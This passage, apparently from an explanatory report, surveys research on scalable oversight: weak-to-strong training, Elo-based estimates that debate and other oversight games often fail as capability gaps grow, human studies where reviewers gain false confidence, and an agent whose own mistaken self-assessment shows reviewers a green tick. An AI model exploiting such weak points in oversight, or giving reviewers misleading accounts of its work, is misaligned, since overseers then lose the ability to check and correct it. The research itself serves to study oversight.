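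*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) improves the method by using the strong model's own answers on questions it appears able to answer. The weak models in its experiments were right about 79% to 84% of the time, compared with about 90% to 93% for strong models trained on correct answers. These weak models were fairly accurate, and reviewers may do much worse on unusual cases. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on biased answers generally doesn't lead to the right ones, however many examples there are.

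### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the weaker side's rating is d points lower, then

weaker side's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

When two ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker side wins about 9% of the time. But a model's rating as an overseer can differ from its rating for general ability, so some forms of oversight may be easier than we would expect from the gap in general ability.

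Engels and colleagues also considered chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time would both work 64% of the time. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. These rates fell when the overseen systems were stronger.

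Even 51.7% isn't reassuring, since a reviewer guessing between two answers would get a single debate right half the time. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, generally stronger models were better at reviewing debates but no better at defeating the reviewer when they were the debaters. Whether a company could rely on debate may therefore depend on whether its reviewers improve as fast as its agents.

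### Expert questions and agent tasks

Recchia and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use AI help on difficult questions in law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. The people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after chatting with the model. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so on average people would have done better to accept every answer.

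Some participants also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the chat. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but participants who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed. This second result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

In a second study, people checked a model's answers by searching online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check them. People became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not they received the advice. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

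The results for agent tasks are no better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge web tasks that an agent had finished. A new display listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People judged correctly 37 times out of 48 with this display and 35 times out of 48 with the usual one, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the usual one.

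This false confidence may come from the display, which the researchers prepared by hand from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer therefore saw a green tick. The tool in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) instead organises evidence from the files an agent changed and the actions it took. Better evidence may not be enough, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing coding agents were about equally confident on every task, even though they found many more defects on some than on others.

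### Testing help where there is no known answer

The researchers in all these experiments needed a reference answer to score the reviewers, even if the reviewers never saw it. The evidence is therefore thinnest for cases like the suitcase refund, which have no agreed answer.

Experiments on controversial topics don't solve this problem. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with strong and opposing beliefs about COVID-19, but each of its 121 claims had a reference answer because experts had already checked it against scientific papers. Kenton and colleagues used known answers only to measure accuracy in their 2026 training experiment. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without verifiable answers, where they expect AI reviewers to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

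Mathematical guarantees have the same problem. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on two rates the user must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person does the check incorrectly. If the first is 20% and the second 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But the retailer can measure these rates only on claims whose truth it already knows, and three checks by the same manager might not be independent.

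One reply is that if a method works on hard questions with hidden answers, it should also work on hard ones whose answers nobody knows yet. This is plausible when the reviewer lacks expertise but a right answer exists, as with a dangerous combination of drugs. Researchers could test it by checking whether the help is as useful on the hardest questions as on easier ones. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that it may not be. The reply is much less convincing when informed people disagree because they want different things, since that isn't a harder version of a factual question.

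Later outcomes could also provide answers that nobody had at the time. To test the method on real exceptions, the retailer could randomly give some managers an AI critique of each damage claim, then check both groups' decisions against the manufacturer's inspection weeks later. It would need about 290 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. Damaged goods may be common enough for that, but a kind of request that comes up twice a month would take 24 years to test. An inspection also can't determine what share of the price is fair.

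Researchers can sometimes estimate an AI system's accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does this with experts who can each rule out a wrong answer but can't identify the right one. Suppose the system chooses among four diagnoses, each from a different specialty. A specialist picked at random from the three fields where the illness doesn't belong rules out the diagnosis in her own field. When the system is wrong, she has a one in three chance of ruling out its choice. If specialists rule out its choice in 5% of cases, its error rate is therefore about 15%. The method still requires each question to have a right answer.

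When there is no single right answer, the retailer could at least measure whether AI help makes managers notice relevant facts, such as the $200 price of the two remaining suitcases. Greater agreement among managers wouldn't prove that the help works. If a critic always argued for $40, managers who read its critiques would probably agree more often, even if $80 was just as fair.
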